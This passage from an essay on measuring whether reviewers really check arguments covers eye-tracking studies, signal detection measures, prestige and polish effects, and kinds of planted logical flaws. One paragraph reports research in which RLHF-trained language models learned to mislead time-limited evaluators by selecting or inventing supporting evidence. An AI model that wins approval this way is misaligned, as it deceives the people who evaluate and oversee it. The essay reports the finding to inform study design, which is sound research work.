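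Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) reanalysed the same data and concluded that mathematicians had often skimmed. They objected that averages hide differences between individual readings, and took an early look at the last line as a sign of skimming. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) with the example of a mathematician whose gaze landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time, then moved down the proof roughly line by line and didn't return to the last line until halfway through. A blink or a head movement could have caused the early look. They argued that never looking at a line early on is good evidence that a reader didn't skim, but that a single early look may mean nothing.

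The six proofs were also much shorter than those in research papers, so in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock recorded ten mathematicians reading papers of 4 to 53 pages from their own fields. They counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten readings was a skim by this definition, although 92% of the mathematicians in an earlier survey had said they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line.

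The mathematicians may have been wrong about their own habits. But Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that they may have misunderstood what mathematicians mean by skimming, and that an entire reading lasting up to an hour might count as a skim. The participants were also reading to summarise a paper's results, not to judge its validity. The dispute is unresolved, but it is a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's statement that she "read it closely", because she may be mistaken or may mean something different by it than the experimenters would.

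*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then had to click on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their memories were no better than guesses about where someone else might have looked. Remembering an hour spent with an argument is a different task, but the result is a reason not to rely only on asking reviewers which passages they examined.

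Wu and Wolfe also report how Kundel and Nodine, with a colleague, classified the lung nodules that clinicians missed on chest X-rays. In about 30% of misses, the clinicians never looked at the nodule. In about 25% they looked at it briefly, and in the remaining 45% they looked at it for longer. The dividing line between a brief and a longer look was 600 milliseconds, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. So the clinicians had looked at most of the nodules they missed. Something similar may happen with planted errors, since a philosopher could reread a premise several times and still accept it.

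A reviewer who misses an error because she didn't look at that part of the paper is not necessarily careless. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched only about 26% of the lung tissue, but that area contained 75% of the nodules. Experts learn where problems are likely to be. An experienced philosopher may similarly read a summary of familiar views quickly and concentrate on the novel step. If the experimenters planted the error in the summary, she may miss it because of a habit that usually works well.

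### Why do the experimenters need intact texts?

A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error, so the experimenters also have to measure how often she objects to texts with no planted error.

Suppose two philosophers, A and B, each read 20 arguments, ten with a planted error and ten intact. Neither sees both versions of the same argument. Both fault eight of the flawed arguments, but A also faults two of the intact ones, while B faults seven. If the experimenters had used only flawed arguments, both reviewers would have scored eight out of ten and seemed equally good.

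The *hit rate* is the share of flawed versions that a reviewer faults, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of intact versions that she faults. Both rates depend on her *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell flawed texts from intact ones, and her *criterion*, which is how much it takes to make her object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to separate the two.

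The theory assumes that each text gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Flawed texts give a stronger impression on average, but some errors are subtle and some intact passages look suspicious, so the impressions from flawed and intact texts overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds her criterion. If she lowers that criterion, she will catch more errors but also fault more intact texts.

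The formulas use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, higher proportions have positive values, and lower ones have negative values. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from flawed and intact texts, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion c is:

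c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell flawed texts from intact ones at all. A negative c means she objects readily, and a positive c means she is reluctant to object.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.8 (z = 0.84) | 0.8 (z = 0.84) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2 (z = −0.84) | 0.7 (z = 0.52) |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32 |
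| c | −½(0.84 − 0.84) = 0 | −½(0.84 + 0.52) = −0.68 |

B catches as many errors as A mainly because she objects to most of what she reads. Under the theory's assumptions, if each reviewer saw a flawed and an intact text side by side and had to say which was flawed, A would be right about 88% of the time and B about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The distinction also matters when a reviewer's performance changes. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to object. Remedies based on that finding would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. If philosophers report fewer planted errors in their fifteenth text than in their first, experimenters need the false-alarm rate to tell whether the philosophers have become worse at detecting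 errors or more lenient.

The experimenters have to score both versions by the same rule. If they counted a hit only when the reviewer named the planted error, the false-alarm rate would be zero, because the intact text doesn't contain that error, and even B would seem highly sensitive. They should instead count any objection to the relevant passage in either version when they calculate d′. They can then report separately how many hits were located objections.

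Restricting the count to one passage also helps because an intact text may contain real flaws, and a philosopher who finds one hasn't raised a false alarm.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

Someone who relies on a reviewer usually sees only her verdict on one argument and wants to know how much to trust it. The *likelihood ratio of an endorsement*, the rate at which she endorses intact versions divided by the rate at which she endorses flawed ones, measures this more directly than d′. If we assume for simplicity that reviewers endorse every text they don't fault, A endorses 80% of the intact texts and 20% of the flawed ones, for a ratio of 4, while B endorses 30% and 20%, for a ratio of 1.5.

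The ratio is the factor by which a reviewer's endorsement should multiply the odds that an argument is free of this kind of error. Suppose an editor thinks a new argument is as likely to contain such an error as not. If A endorses it, the odds that it is free of the error rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If B endorses it, they rise only to 3:2, or 60%. Both probabilities would be lower if such errors were more common. When a reviewer's ratio is 1, her endorsement is no evidence that the argument is free of the error, however distinguished she is.

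This ratio depends on a reviewer's readiness to object as well as her d′. By the formulas, a reviewer C with A's sensitivity and B's readiness to object would fault about 94% of flawed texts and 44% of intact ones. The ratio for her endorsements would be about 9, more than twice A's, because she would endorse so few flawed arguments. An editor with plenty of good submissions might prefer C, while one who wants to avoid losing good papers might prefer A, since C would reject nearly half of the intact arguments.

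These numbers are much less certain than they look when they come from only ten texts of each kind. If A and B were equally likely to fault intact texts, a difference as large as two versus seven out of ten would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, by a standard test for small samples. Perfect scores are also a problem. If a reviewer faults all ten flawed texts, her hit rate is 1, so its z and the likelihood ratio of her endorsements are both infinite.

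Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of texts of each kind. With it, a reviewer who faulted all ten flawed texts and two intact ones would have a likelihood ratio of 17, which is still high but no longer implies that she can't make a mistake. The correction lowers A's d′ from 1.68 to about 1.50.

The formula for d′ also assumes that the impressions from both kinds of text follow bell curves with the same spread. If they don't, a reviewer's d′ can change just because she becomes harsher or more lenient. Experimenters can test this assumption if reviewers rate how confident they are that each text is flawed, but not from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

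Even accurate numbers only measure how a reviewer performed on a particular set of texts. A's eight hits may mean that she checked all ten flawed texts and overlooked two subtle errors, or that she checked eight and accepted two without much thought. Objections that point to the error make it very likely that she checked the relevant steps in those eight texts, but they don't show that she checked the next argument she endorses, which may be longer, outside her field, or read when she has less time. Her ratio of 4 is good evidence about that endorsement only to the extent that the new argument and the way she reads it resemble those in the test.

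## How can a test show that an argument's source or polish moved the reviewer?

A test could give 40 philosophers the same argument for the moral claims of octopuses. Twenty of them, chosen at random, get a copy with a famous moral philosopher's name at the top, and the other 20 get an otherwise identical copy with no name. If 16 of those who saw the name endorse the argument and only 9 of the others do, the name probably made the difference, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in twenty.

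Experimenters can test polish the same way, by giving one group a fluent copy of an argument and the other group a clumsy one. In both cases they have to assign the copies at random. If they instead compared a famous author's real papers with an unknown author's, the arguments would differ as well as the names.

### Leniency and weaker checking

This simple experiment can show that the name raised endorsements, but not how. Reviewers who saw the name may have checked the argument as carefully as everyone else and then given it the benefit of the doubt, or they may have checked it less carefully. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters need four groups, which differ in whether reviewers see the name and whether the argument contains a planted error.

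The invented figures below show what each possibility would look like.

| | No name | Famous name, if reviewers become lenient | Famous name, if reviewers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the intact version | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| Endorse the flawed version | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

If the experimenters had used only the intact version, they would have seen endorsements rise from 69% to 84% whether the name made reviewers more lenient or made them check less. The flawed version lets them distinguish these two effects. Lenient reviewers endorse more arguments of both kinds, but they can tell flawed from intact arguments as well as before. Reviewers who check less endorse many more flawed arguments, and their sensitivity falls by half. Only this second pattern is evidence that the name weakened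 the checking.

Leniency still makes an endorsement less informative, as the last row shows. An editor who knows that reviewers are lenient towards famous authors can allow for it, but she can't recover objections that nobody looked for.

Counting the errors that reviewers report is not enough to separate the two patterns, because a lenient reviewer may notice the stray "only" and decide that it isn't worth mentioning, which looks the same as missing it. The orthopaedic reviewers who reported fewer errors in the manuscript with the positive result may also have noticed errors that they didn't report. The study can't rule this out, because none of them read a version without the errors.

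The four-group experiment needs roughly four times as many reviewers to detect a change in the gap in endorsements between flawed and intact versions as it needs to detect an equally large change in overall endorsements. This may be one reason why most research on source and polish has measured only approval.

### Two famous surgeons

Okike and colleagues (2016) measured both approval and error detection. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it, and sent it to reviewers of the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. According to HealthDay (2016), the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to receive the manuscript with or without these names. The journal regularly sends out manuscripts both ways, so neither version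 would have looked odd, and the reviewers did not know the manuscript was part of a study.

*Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers who saw the authors' names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The two groups found the same number of planted errors. Okike told Retraction Watch (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016) that both groups had found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Reviewers who saw the names also gave higher marks for the methods, the results and most other aspects of the paper, usually by about one point out of ten.

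The researchers had expected the names to increase acceptance and reduce error detection, according to the trial record reproduced in MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*. Acceptance increased, but error detection was similar with and without the names. This similarity does not establish that the names left checking unaffected, because reviewers without them already found so few errors that famous names could hardly have reduced the number much further. A test with easier errors might have revealed a difference. Okike called the significance of the finding unclear and suggested that reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues.

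No reviewer read a version without the errors, so the trial also can't show whether the names changed reviewers' ability to tell a flawed paper from an intact one. It compared famous names only with no names at all. A reader commenting under the interview pointed out that the researchers never tried the names of obscure authors, so the trial can't rule out that reviewers are kinder to any author whose name they can see.

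The size of the effect on acceptance is also uncertain. The two groups had only 62 and 57 reviewers, so a true difference anywhere between about 4 and 33 percentage points would fit the data reasonably well. Okike acknowledged that several earlier randomised trials had found no such bias. More recently, Pleskac and colleagues compared reviews with and without authors' names in a field study, and INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025) summarises their answer as "it's complicated". For instance, reviews favoured senior co-authors when names were visible.

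### Mathematicians and famous names

Reviewers of a scientific paper have to trust its authors about many things, such as whether they collected the data properly. A mathematical argument is closer to a philosophical one, because most of what a reader needs to judge it is on the page. One might therefore expect mathematicians to ignore the author's name.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested the effect of an argument's source in three online experiments. In the first, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments and rated how persuasive they found each one, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, participants were randomly assigned to be told or not told who wrote it.

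One argument, by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, supported the conjecture that a million sevens occur in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Gowers argued that the digits of π seem to behave like random ones, and that a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. This is a reason to believe the conjecture but not a proof. Another argument, by J. E. Littlewood, was a single picture, which he offered as the only proof a theorem needed. The remaining argument was an ordinary formal proof from a textbook.

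The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, who was as eminent as the other two. The third, with 214, used the textbook proof again but changed the instructions. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings without and with the author's name.

| Argument | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
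| Gowers on the digits of π | 36% → 46% | 28% → 40% | 24% → 36% |
| Littlewood's picture | 36% → 53% | 40% → 64% | 36% → 48% |
| Textbook proof | 82% → 80% | – | 90% → 84% |
| Pólya's proof | – | 79% → 79% | – |

The names made the two informal arguments considerably more persuasive. They did not make either of the formal proofs more persuasive, and the drop in the textbook proof's persuasiveness in the third experiment could have been due to chance.

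Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain the pattern by suggesting that a name affects readers only when they are still uncertain after reading the argument. Mathematicians who had followed the formal proofs had little doubt left, while the picture left many of them unsure. The students' reactions to the picture fit this explanation. Littlewood's name did not make it more persuasive to them, and they seem to have already made up their minds, since many of those who commented objected that a picture is not a proof. However, the researchers inferred uncertainty from the ratings and comments rather than measuring it directly, so the explanation needs an independent test.

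If this explanation is right, famous names should matter more in philosophy than in mathematics, because even a good philosophical argument usually leaves readers with doubts. They should also matter more when an argument is very hard or the reader is short of time. A philosopher reading a long AI-written paper outside her field may both find the argument very hard and be short of time.

Some participants in the earlier experiments had apparently thought they were being asked whether a journal should publish the argument. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore asked new participants how far they were persuaded by the information in the argument alone. The names still raised the ratings of both informal arguments by more than 11 points. Telling participants to judge only the argument evidently doesn't stop a name from affecting their ratings, so experimenters who want to remove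 that effect should hide the name. The results surprised many of the mathematicians who asked to hear about them, which suggests that they would not have reported being influenced.

None of the arguments contained a planted error, so these experiments can't show whether the names made mathematicians check less, and they may have made them check more. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos mention interviews by Keith Weber in which several mathematicians said they might spend longer on a doubtful step before rejecting it if the proof was by an expert rather than a student. Extra time spent on a famous author's argument could therefore be time spent looking for a way to make it work, even though reading times alone would make these readers look the most critical.

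### When readers guess that an AI wrote the text

An AI label could lower or raise a reviewer's opinion of an argument, since some philosophers may distrust anything a language model wrote and others may be impressed by a system's reputation. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied a related question in *A moral Turing test*. Qian works at Google DeepMind and the other two at European universities.

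Researchers collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday choices from 30 people and two of OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 models. Each answer had a yes-or-no judgement and a short written justification. The researchers then recruited 230 other people online to read about 45 answers each. For each answer, participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the judgement and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

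For the unedited answers, participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI.

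The bias may be real, but this result is weak evidence for it because participants chose the labels themselves. Someone who expects machines to be cold might dislike a justification for pushing the man off the bridge and conclude that a machine wrote it. The disagreement would then cause the belief about the source, and the correlation would be the same. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to label the same answers "human" or "AI" at random.

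Another design avoids the problem of guesses by raising the question of authorship only after readers have judged the content. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of American adults compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, with one in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. They judged the content assuming that people had written all of it, and only then learned that they would have to identify the computer. This measures readers' opinions of the texts more cleanly, but it can't show how an AI label would affect those opinions, because nobody judged the content with such a label.

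Even when labels are randomly assigned, the results can be hard to interpret without a group that sees no label. If readers rate the same text higher when it is labelled "human" than when it is labelled "AI", they may be marking up the human or marking down the AI. Garcia and colleagues describe earlier work on material such as advertisements, in which revealing the source narrowed the ratings gap between AI-made and human-made content without changing the ratings of the AI-made content. Those readers seem to have favoured human work rather than penalised AI work.

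The participants in the dilemma study were not philosophers, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for newer models, whose moral justifications are much better. The researchers also measured agreement by averaging two answers, one about the judgement and one about the justification. A test of whether reviewers check the reasoning would have to keep those answers separate.

### Dr Fox and the unrelated equation

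The most famous experiment on polish used a lecture instead of a written text. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired a distinguished-looking actor, introduced him as Dr Fox, and gave him an impressive fake biography. According to Armstrong (1980), the actor lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. The lecture consisted of meaningless words, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. In a questionnaire afterwards, the audience described it as clear and stimulating, and nobody had realised it was nonsense.

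The Dr Fox lecture is weak evidence that a good performance can stop an expert audience from using its judgement. Dr Fox had impressive credentials as well as an impressive manner, so the result could be an effect of source, polish or both. The experimenters did not have a dull speaker deliver the same nonsense or have Dr Fox give a sensible lecture, so there was nothing to compare his ratings with. The listeners were also not experts in game theory, and some may have assumed that the parts they couldn't follow made sense to people who were.

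According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the original researchers thought that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something, even if its content was meaningless. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, tested this by showing the original video to new groups of students. The students enjoyed the lecture, as the 1973 audience had, but did not believe they had learned anything from it.

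The original questionnaire seems to have measured whether people liked the lecture, which they could do without being fooled. This is a serious problem for the usual moral of the story. Experimenters who study philosophers can make the same mistake by asking whether a paper is good or impressive. A philosopher might truthfully answer yes while thinking its main argument fails. The experimenters should instead ask whether the premises support the conclusion.

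A better experiment on the Dr Fox effect varied content and delivery separately. According to an abstract that Discover reproduced, 207 students rated lectures that differed in how much content they had and how "seductive" the delivery was, then took a 26-question test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but their ratings did not reflect the amount of content when the delivery was seductive.

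A study of philosophers should look for this pattern, in which the delivery raised the ratings and also made them worse at separating good lectures from poor ones. However, nearly everyone may have given the seductive lectures top marks, leaving no room on the scale for the better ones to score higher. Students who saw the seductive lectures also did better on the test, perhaps because they paid more attention. Good prose might likewise help a philosopher understand an argument while making her verdict on it less reliable.

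Polish can also sway a reviewer by making a text harder to understand. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about how a community of foragers shares food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation from an unrelated paper about reaction times, and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract.

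| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

Across all participants, the equation raised the rating by 4.7 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 21 points between individuals. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so general experience of reading research did not protect them. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training did, but notes that the groups may have differed in other ways. He also cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying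 to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

The scientists and mathematicians in the table did less well than it may seem. The added sentence claimed that the research had developed a model of something the abstract never mentioned, and a reader who noticed this flaw should have lowered the rating. Their average fell by only 1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. They may have recognised the equation as irrelevant and ignored it, or many of them may never have tried to work out what it meant. Eriksson's ratings can't show which, but asking them to explain any weaknesses in the abstract could have.

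For philosophers, the equivalent of the stray equation might be a page of formal logic that adds nothing to the argument. Reviewers who work with formal logic every day would probably notice that it adds nothing, while others might take it as a sign of rigour. Experimenters should therefore record their reviewers' specialities and not assume that a philosopher who resists polish in her own field will also resist it in others.

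### Changing the prose without changing the argument

The experimenters knew that Dr Fox's jokes and Eriksson's equation added no substance. Rewriting a whole philosophical argument in better or worse prose without changing its reasoning is much harder because, as Kaufman warns, new wording often means a new argument.

Garcia and colleagues faced a version of this difficulty when they had a language model rewrite one set of AI answers to look more human. The rewrites had to keep the meaning but use simple language, include an occasional spelling mistake, and stay under 120 characters, or about 20 words. Participants became worse at recognising the AI answers, and in the most difficult dilemmas they agreed with them about as often as with the human ones. A justification of several sentences can rarely shrink to 120 characters without losing some of its reasons, so participants may have been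 responding to a weaker argument rather than to the loss of polish. The preference for the original answers in this set had also been too small to rule out chance.

Experimenters can help keep the argument the same in the fluent and clumsy texts by writing both from one numbered list of premises. Philosophers who don't know the purpose of the study can then reconstruct the premises from each text. If they reconstruct "any being that can suffer has moral claims on us" from one text and "beings that can suffer usually have moral claims on us" from the other, the rewriting has changed the argument and the pair is unusable. Other readers can check that one text is easier or more impressive to read, because without a noticeable difference in polish, a null result wouldn't show whether polish affects reviewers.

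The planted error also has to be equally easy to see in both texts. A stray "only" is easier to spot in a short, clear sentence than in one with four subordinate clauses. If reviewers find fewer errors in the clumsy text, it may be because the errors are harder to see there. Fluent prose could therefore help reviewers detect errors while also making them more inclined to approve, and a study that measured only endorsements would not show the improvement in detection.

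Developers often train language models by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effects of this training on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. The training made answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time but no more correct, and the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The experiment shows what can happen when developers reward approval, but it is a poor measure of what polish does by itself, because the models also learned to select or invent supporting evidence. It also used models that companies have since replaced, so it doesn't establish how often current systems mislead their evaluators.

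### Is it reasonable to use the source?

The surgeons and mathematicians who gave more credit to famous authors may have been behaving sensibly. One mathematician, commenting on the argument about π, explained that a reputable author would presumably mention any evidence against his claim if he knew of it. Gowers is an expert, so he would probably know of any such evidence. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue more generally that some mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced of a claim on authority, and sometimes remain unsure after reading a proof.

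Schwitzgebel, in an argument that Daily Nous reported in July 2026, gives philosophers another reason to care who chose the words. He thinks writing a sentence is very different from approving one. A writer has to search for the right word, while someone approving a language model's draft can easily let an approximate word pass. Experts may also choose words based on distinctions they couldn't explain. If he is right, an expert's own text is less likely to contain a misplaced "only" than an equally fluent text the expert merely approved, and a reader can reasonably be less suspicious of it.

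Even if all of this is true, a reviewer who relies on trust in the source has not added a check of her own. Suppose an editor knows from experience that four out of five arguments by a certain author are free of serious errors, so the odds that the author's new argument is free of them are 4:1. One reviewer recognises the author and would endorse anything by her, so his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds remain 4:1. Another reviewer checks the argument, and her endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 4 whoever the author is. If she endorses it, the odds rise to 16:1, or a probability of about 94%.

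The first reviewer is right to trust the author, and he will be right about her arguments four times out of five. But the editor already knew her record, so if he treats the endorsement as additional evidence, he counts her reputation twice. If the editor had not known who wrote the paper, he could have inferred from the endorsement that the author probably had a good record.

Readers of journals face the same problem. Schwitzgebel says that publication in a leading journal is evidence of an argument's quality, because several experts have judged it by demanding standards. In the comments at Daily Nous, Dale Miller suggested that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence that it hardly matters any more whether a human wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, arguing that published papers vary greatly in quality and that the author has usually thought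 about the topic much more than the referees.

Both of them assume that the referees contributed something of their own. If the referees checked the argument, the paper's publication is new evidence and makes Miller's suggestion much more plausible, but if they accepted the paper because they guessed who had written it, its publication adds little evidence beyond the author's name. Readers can't tell which happened from the published paper, but an editor could get some idea by testing whether referees' verdicts on flawed papers change with the author's name.

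Trust in a human philosopher is reasonable partly because other people have checked her earlier arguments and found them sound. A new AI system might earn trust in the same way. But if the philosophers who endorsed its first hundred arguments were relying on fluent prose or the developer's reputation, their endorsements would not be a good reason to trust its next one.

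## What counts as an error in a philosophical argument?

Philosophy has few settled rules like the requirement that randomisation in a medical trial be unbiased. Philosophers routinely dispute one another's premises and sometimes disagree about whether the premises support the conclusion. If experimenters plant a "flaw" that half the profession would defend, a reviewer who accepts the flawed version may have checked it carefully and agreed with that half.

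### Validity and soundness

An argument is *valid* if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "All fish can fly; octopuses are fish; so octopuses can fly" is valid, although both premises are false. "Octopuses have eight arms, so octopuses can suffer" has a true premise and perhaps a true conclusion, but it is invalid.

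The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* lists four possible responses to an argument. A reader can accept it as sound, grant that it is valid but reject a premise, grant the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, or reject both the premises and the reasoning. A reviewer who writes only that an argument fails could mean any of the last three.

Philosophers can agree that an argument is valid while disagreeing about almost everything else in it. Suppose that God infallibly believed yesterday that you will answer the phone at nine tomorrow. Nobody can now do anything about the past, including that belief. Since the belief can't be false, nobody can do anything about your answering the phone either, so you will not answer it freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004, last revised February 2026) reports a consensus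 that a careful ten-step version of this argument, or something close to it, is valid.

Philosophers have attacked four premises of the argument that infallible foreknowledge rules out free will. William of Ockham, for example, denied that all of the past is fixed in the way the argument requires, and Boethius denied that God has beliefs at particular times. Others accept the reasoning and conclude that nobody has infallible foreknowledge, or that people lack free will.

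A planted-error test only needs reviewers to agree on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If experimenters deleted the premise that nobody can do anything about the past, a follower of Ockham and someone who denies free will could both see that the conclusion no longer followed, though they would still disagree about whether it was true.

### Six kinds of flaw

This table lists flaws roughly in order, from those a reader can recognise from the argument alone to those that require knowledge of the wider debate.

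| Flaw | Example | What a reviewer needs in order to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid step | Every being that can suffer has moral claims on us; plants cannot suffer; so plants have no moral claims on us. | The argument alone |
| A word used in two senses | Every law has a lawgiver; there are laws of nature; so nature has a lawgiver. | Attention to what "law" means each time |
| A conclusion stronger than its premises | Octopuses avoid places where they were hurt, so it is certain that they suffer. | A view of how strong the evidence is |
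| A premise that assumes the conclusion | Octopuses have moral claims on us, because we owe it to them not to harm them. | A view of what is in dispute |
| A misreported source | Ockham reconciled foreknowledge with free will by placing God outside time. | Knowledge of the source, or a look at it |
| An omitted known counterexample | Anyone who has good evidence for a true belief has knowledge. | Knowledge of the debate |

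The octopus argument in the third row would be invalid even if its conclusion were only that octopuses probably suffer, since they might avoid those places without feeling anything. But it might then be a good argument, because many philosophical arguments are meant only to make a conclusion likely. Experimenters can plant an error in such an argument by changing "probably" to "certainly". The exaggeration should be large, because reviewers will disagree about a small one.

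An argument can be valid even if one of its premises assumes the conclusion. For example, if we owe it to octopuses not to harm them, it follows that they have moral claims on us. The argument is still faulty because nobody who doubted the conclusion would accept the premise. Philosophers often disagree about whether an opponent's premise has this fault, so this kind of planted error works best when the premise restates the conclusion in other words.

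It is easy to confirm that an author misreported a source, but the mistake may not matter to the argument. If a paper confuses Ockham with Boethius in a historical aside, its main argument may still be sound. Experimenters should therefore misreport something the argument relies on, such as an opponent's position that the paper then claims to refute.

The last example in the table overlooks a well-known problem. Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has good evidence for a true belief about the time, but most philosophers would deny that she knows what time it is. Edmund Gettier made counterexamples like this famous in 1963. They are a problem only for the claim that true belief and good evidence are *enough* for knowledge, so an author who claims only that knowledge *requires* them can omit such cases without making an error.

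Omissions matter particularly in arguments that only make their conclusions likely, because an added premise can ruin such an argument but can't make a valid one invalid. Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, imagines that 98% of pneumonia patients recover and that Josephine has pneumonia. Her chance of recovery seems excellent until we learn that she is in her eighties and that only 23% of pneumonia patients that age recover. An author who knew her age and left it out would have misled the reader without writing anything false.

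### A worked pair

The following argument contains an invalid step:

> Necessarily, what is known is true. I know that I will sign tomorrow. So, necessarily, I will sign.

The intact version has the same two premises and concludes only that I will sign.

"Necessarily" means here that something could not have been otherwise in any possible circumstances. There are four combinations of signing and knowing to consider.

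| | I know beforehand that I will sign | I don't know beforehand that I will sign |
|---|---|---|
| I sign | Possible | Possible |
| I don't sign | Impossible | Possible |

The first premise rules out only the case in which I know that I will sign but don't, because nobody can know something false. Suppose I know that I will sign, and I do. Both premises are then true, and so is the intact version's conclusion that I will sign. But I could have changed my mind overnight, in which case I would not have signed and would never have known that I would. So it was not necessary that I sign, and the flawed version has true premises and a false conclusion.

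Logicians describe this as a mistake about the *scope* of "necessarily", meaning how much of the sentence the word applies to. If □ stands for "necessarily", K for "I know that I will sign" and S for "I will sign", the first premise tells us that

□(K → S),

which means that the whole conditional "if I know that I will sign, then I will sign" could not be false. To reach its conclusion, the flawed version needs

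K → □S,

which means that if I know that I will sign, then my signing could not have failed to happen. The second formula doesn't follow from the first.

Ordinary English makes the two easy to confuse. Swartz gives the example of his brother Paul, who has one daughter and two sons. Paul didn't have to have any children, but he could not have had two sons and no son. It seems natural to express this by saying that if Paul has two sons, then he has to have at least one son, but that wording can suggest that he had to have a son.

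The sentence "if I know that I will sign, then I must sign" could mean either that, necessarily, if I know that I will sign, then I will sign, or that if I know that I will sign, then my signing is necessary. A reviewer who reads it the first way might object that the conclusion doesn't follow, and one who reads it the second way might object that the premise is false. Both have found the same mistake, so the people scoring the reviews should count either objection as locating it.

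The experimenters also have to make sure that a reviewer can't reasonably read a better argument into the text. If "necessarily" could mean "beyond anyone's control now", a reviewer might supply the premises that the past is fixed and that the knowledge is infallible, and arrive at something like the valid argument about God's beliefs. The text should therefore define the word. It also helps that the example is about ordinary knowledge, because most contemporary accounts of knowledge don't require it to be infallible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

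### The same mistake in ordinary prose

The worked pair is useful for explaining the mistake, but it would make a poor test. The flawed version ends with a startling claim, and a reviewer who believes in free will might reject it without noticing which step went wrong. The flaw is less conspicuous when both versions reach the same modest conclusion. This passage adapts a sceptical argument that Swartz discusses:

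> To know something is to be right about it, so a juror who knows that the defendant was at the scene cannot be mistaken about that. But witnesses lie and memories fade, and even a careful juror could be mistaken. So even a careful juror does not know that the defendant was there. The law should not demand from jurors what a careful juror may fail to provide, so it should not demand knowledge.

The intact version differs only in the first three sentences:

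> To know something is to be right about it, so a juror who wrongly believes that the defendant was at the scene does not know it. But witnesses lie and memories fade, and even a careful juror is sometimes mistaken and so sometimes lacks knowledge. The law should not demand from jurors what a careful juror may fail to provide, so it should not demand knowledge.

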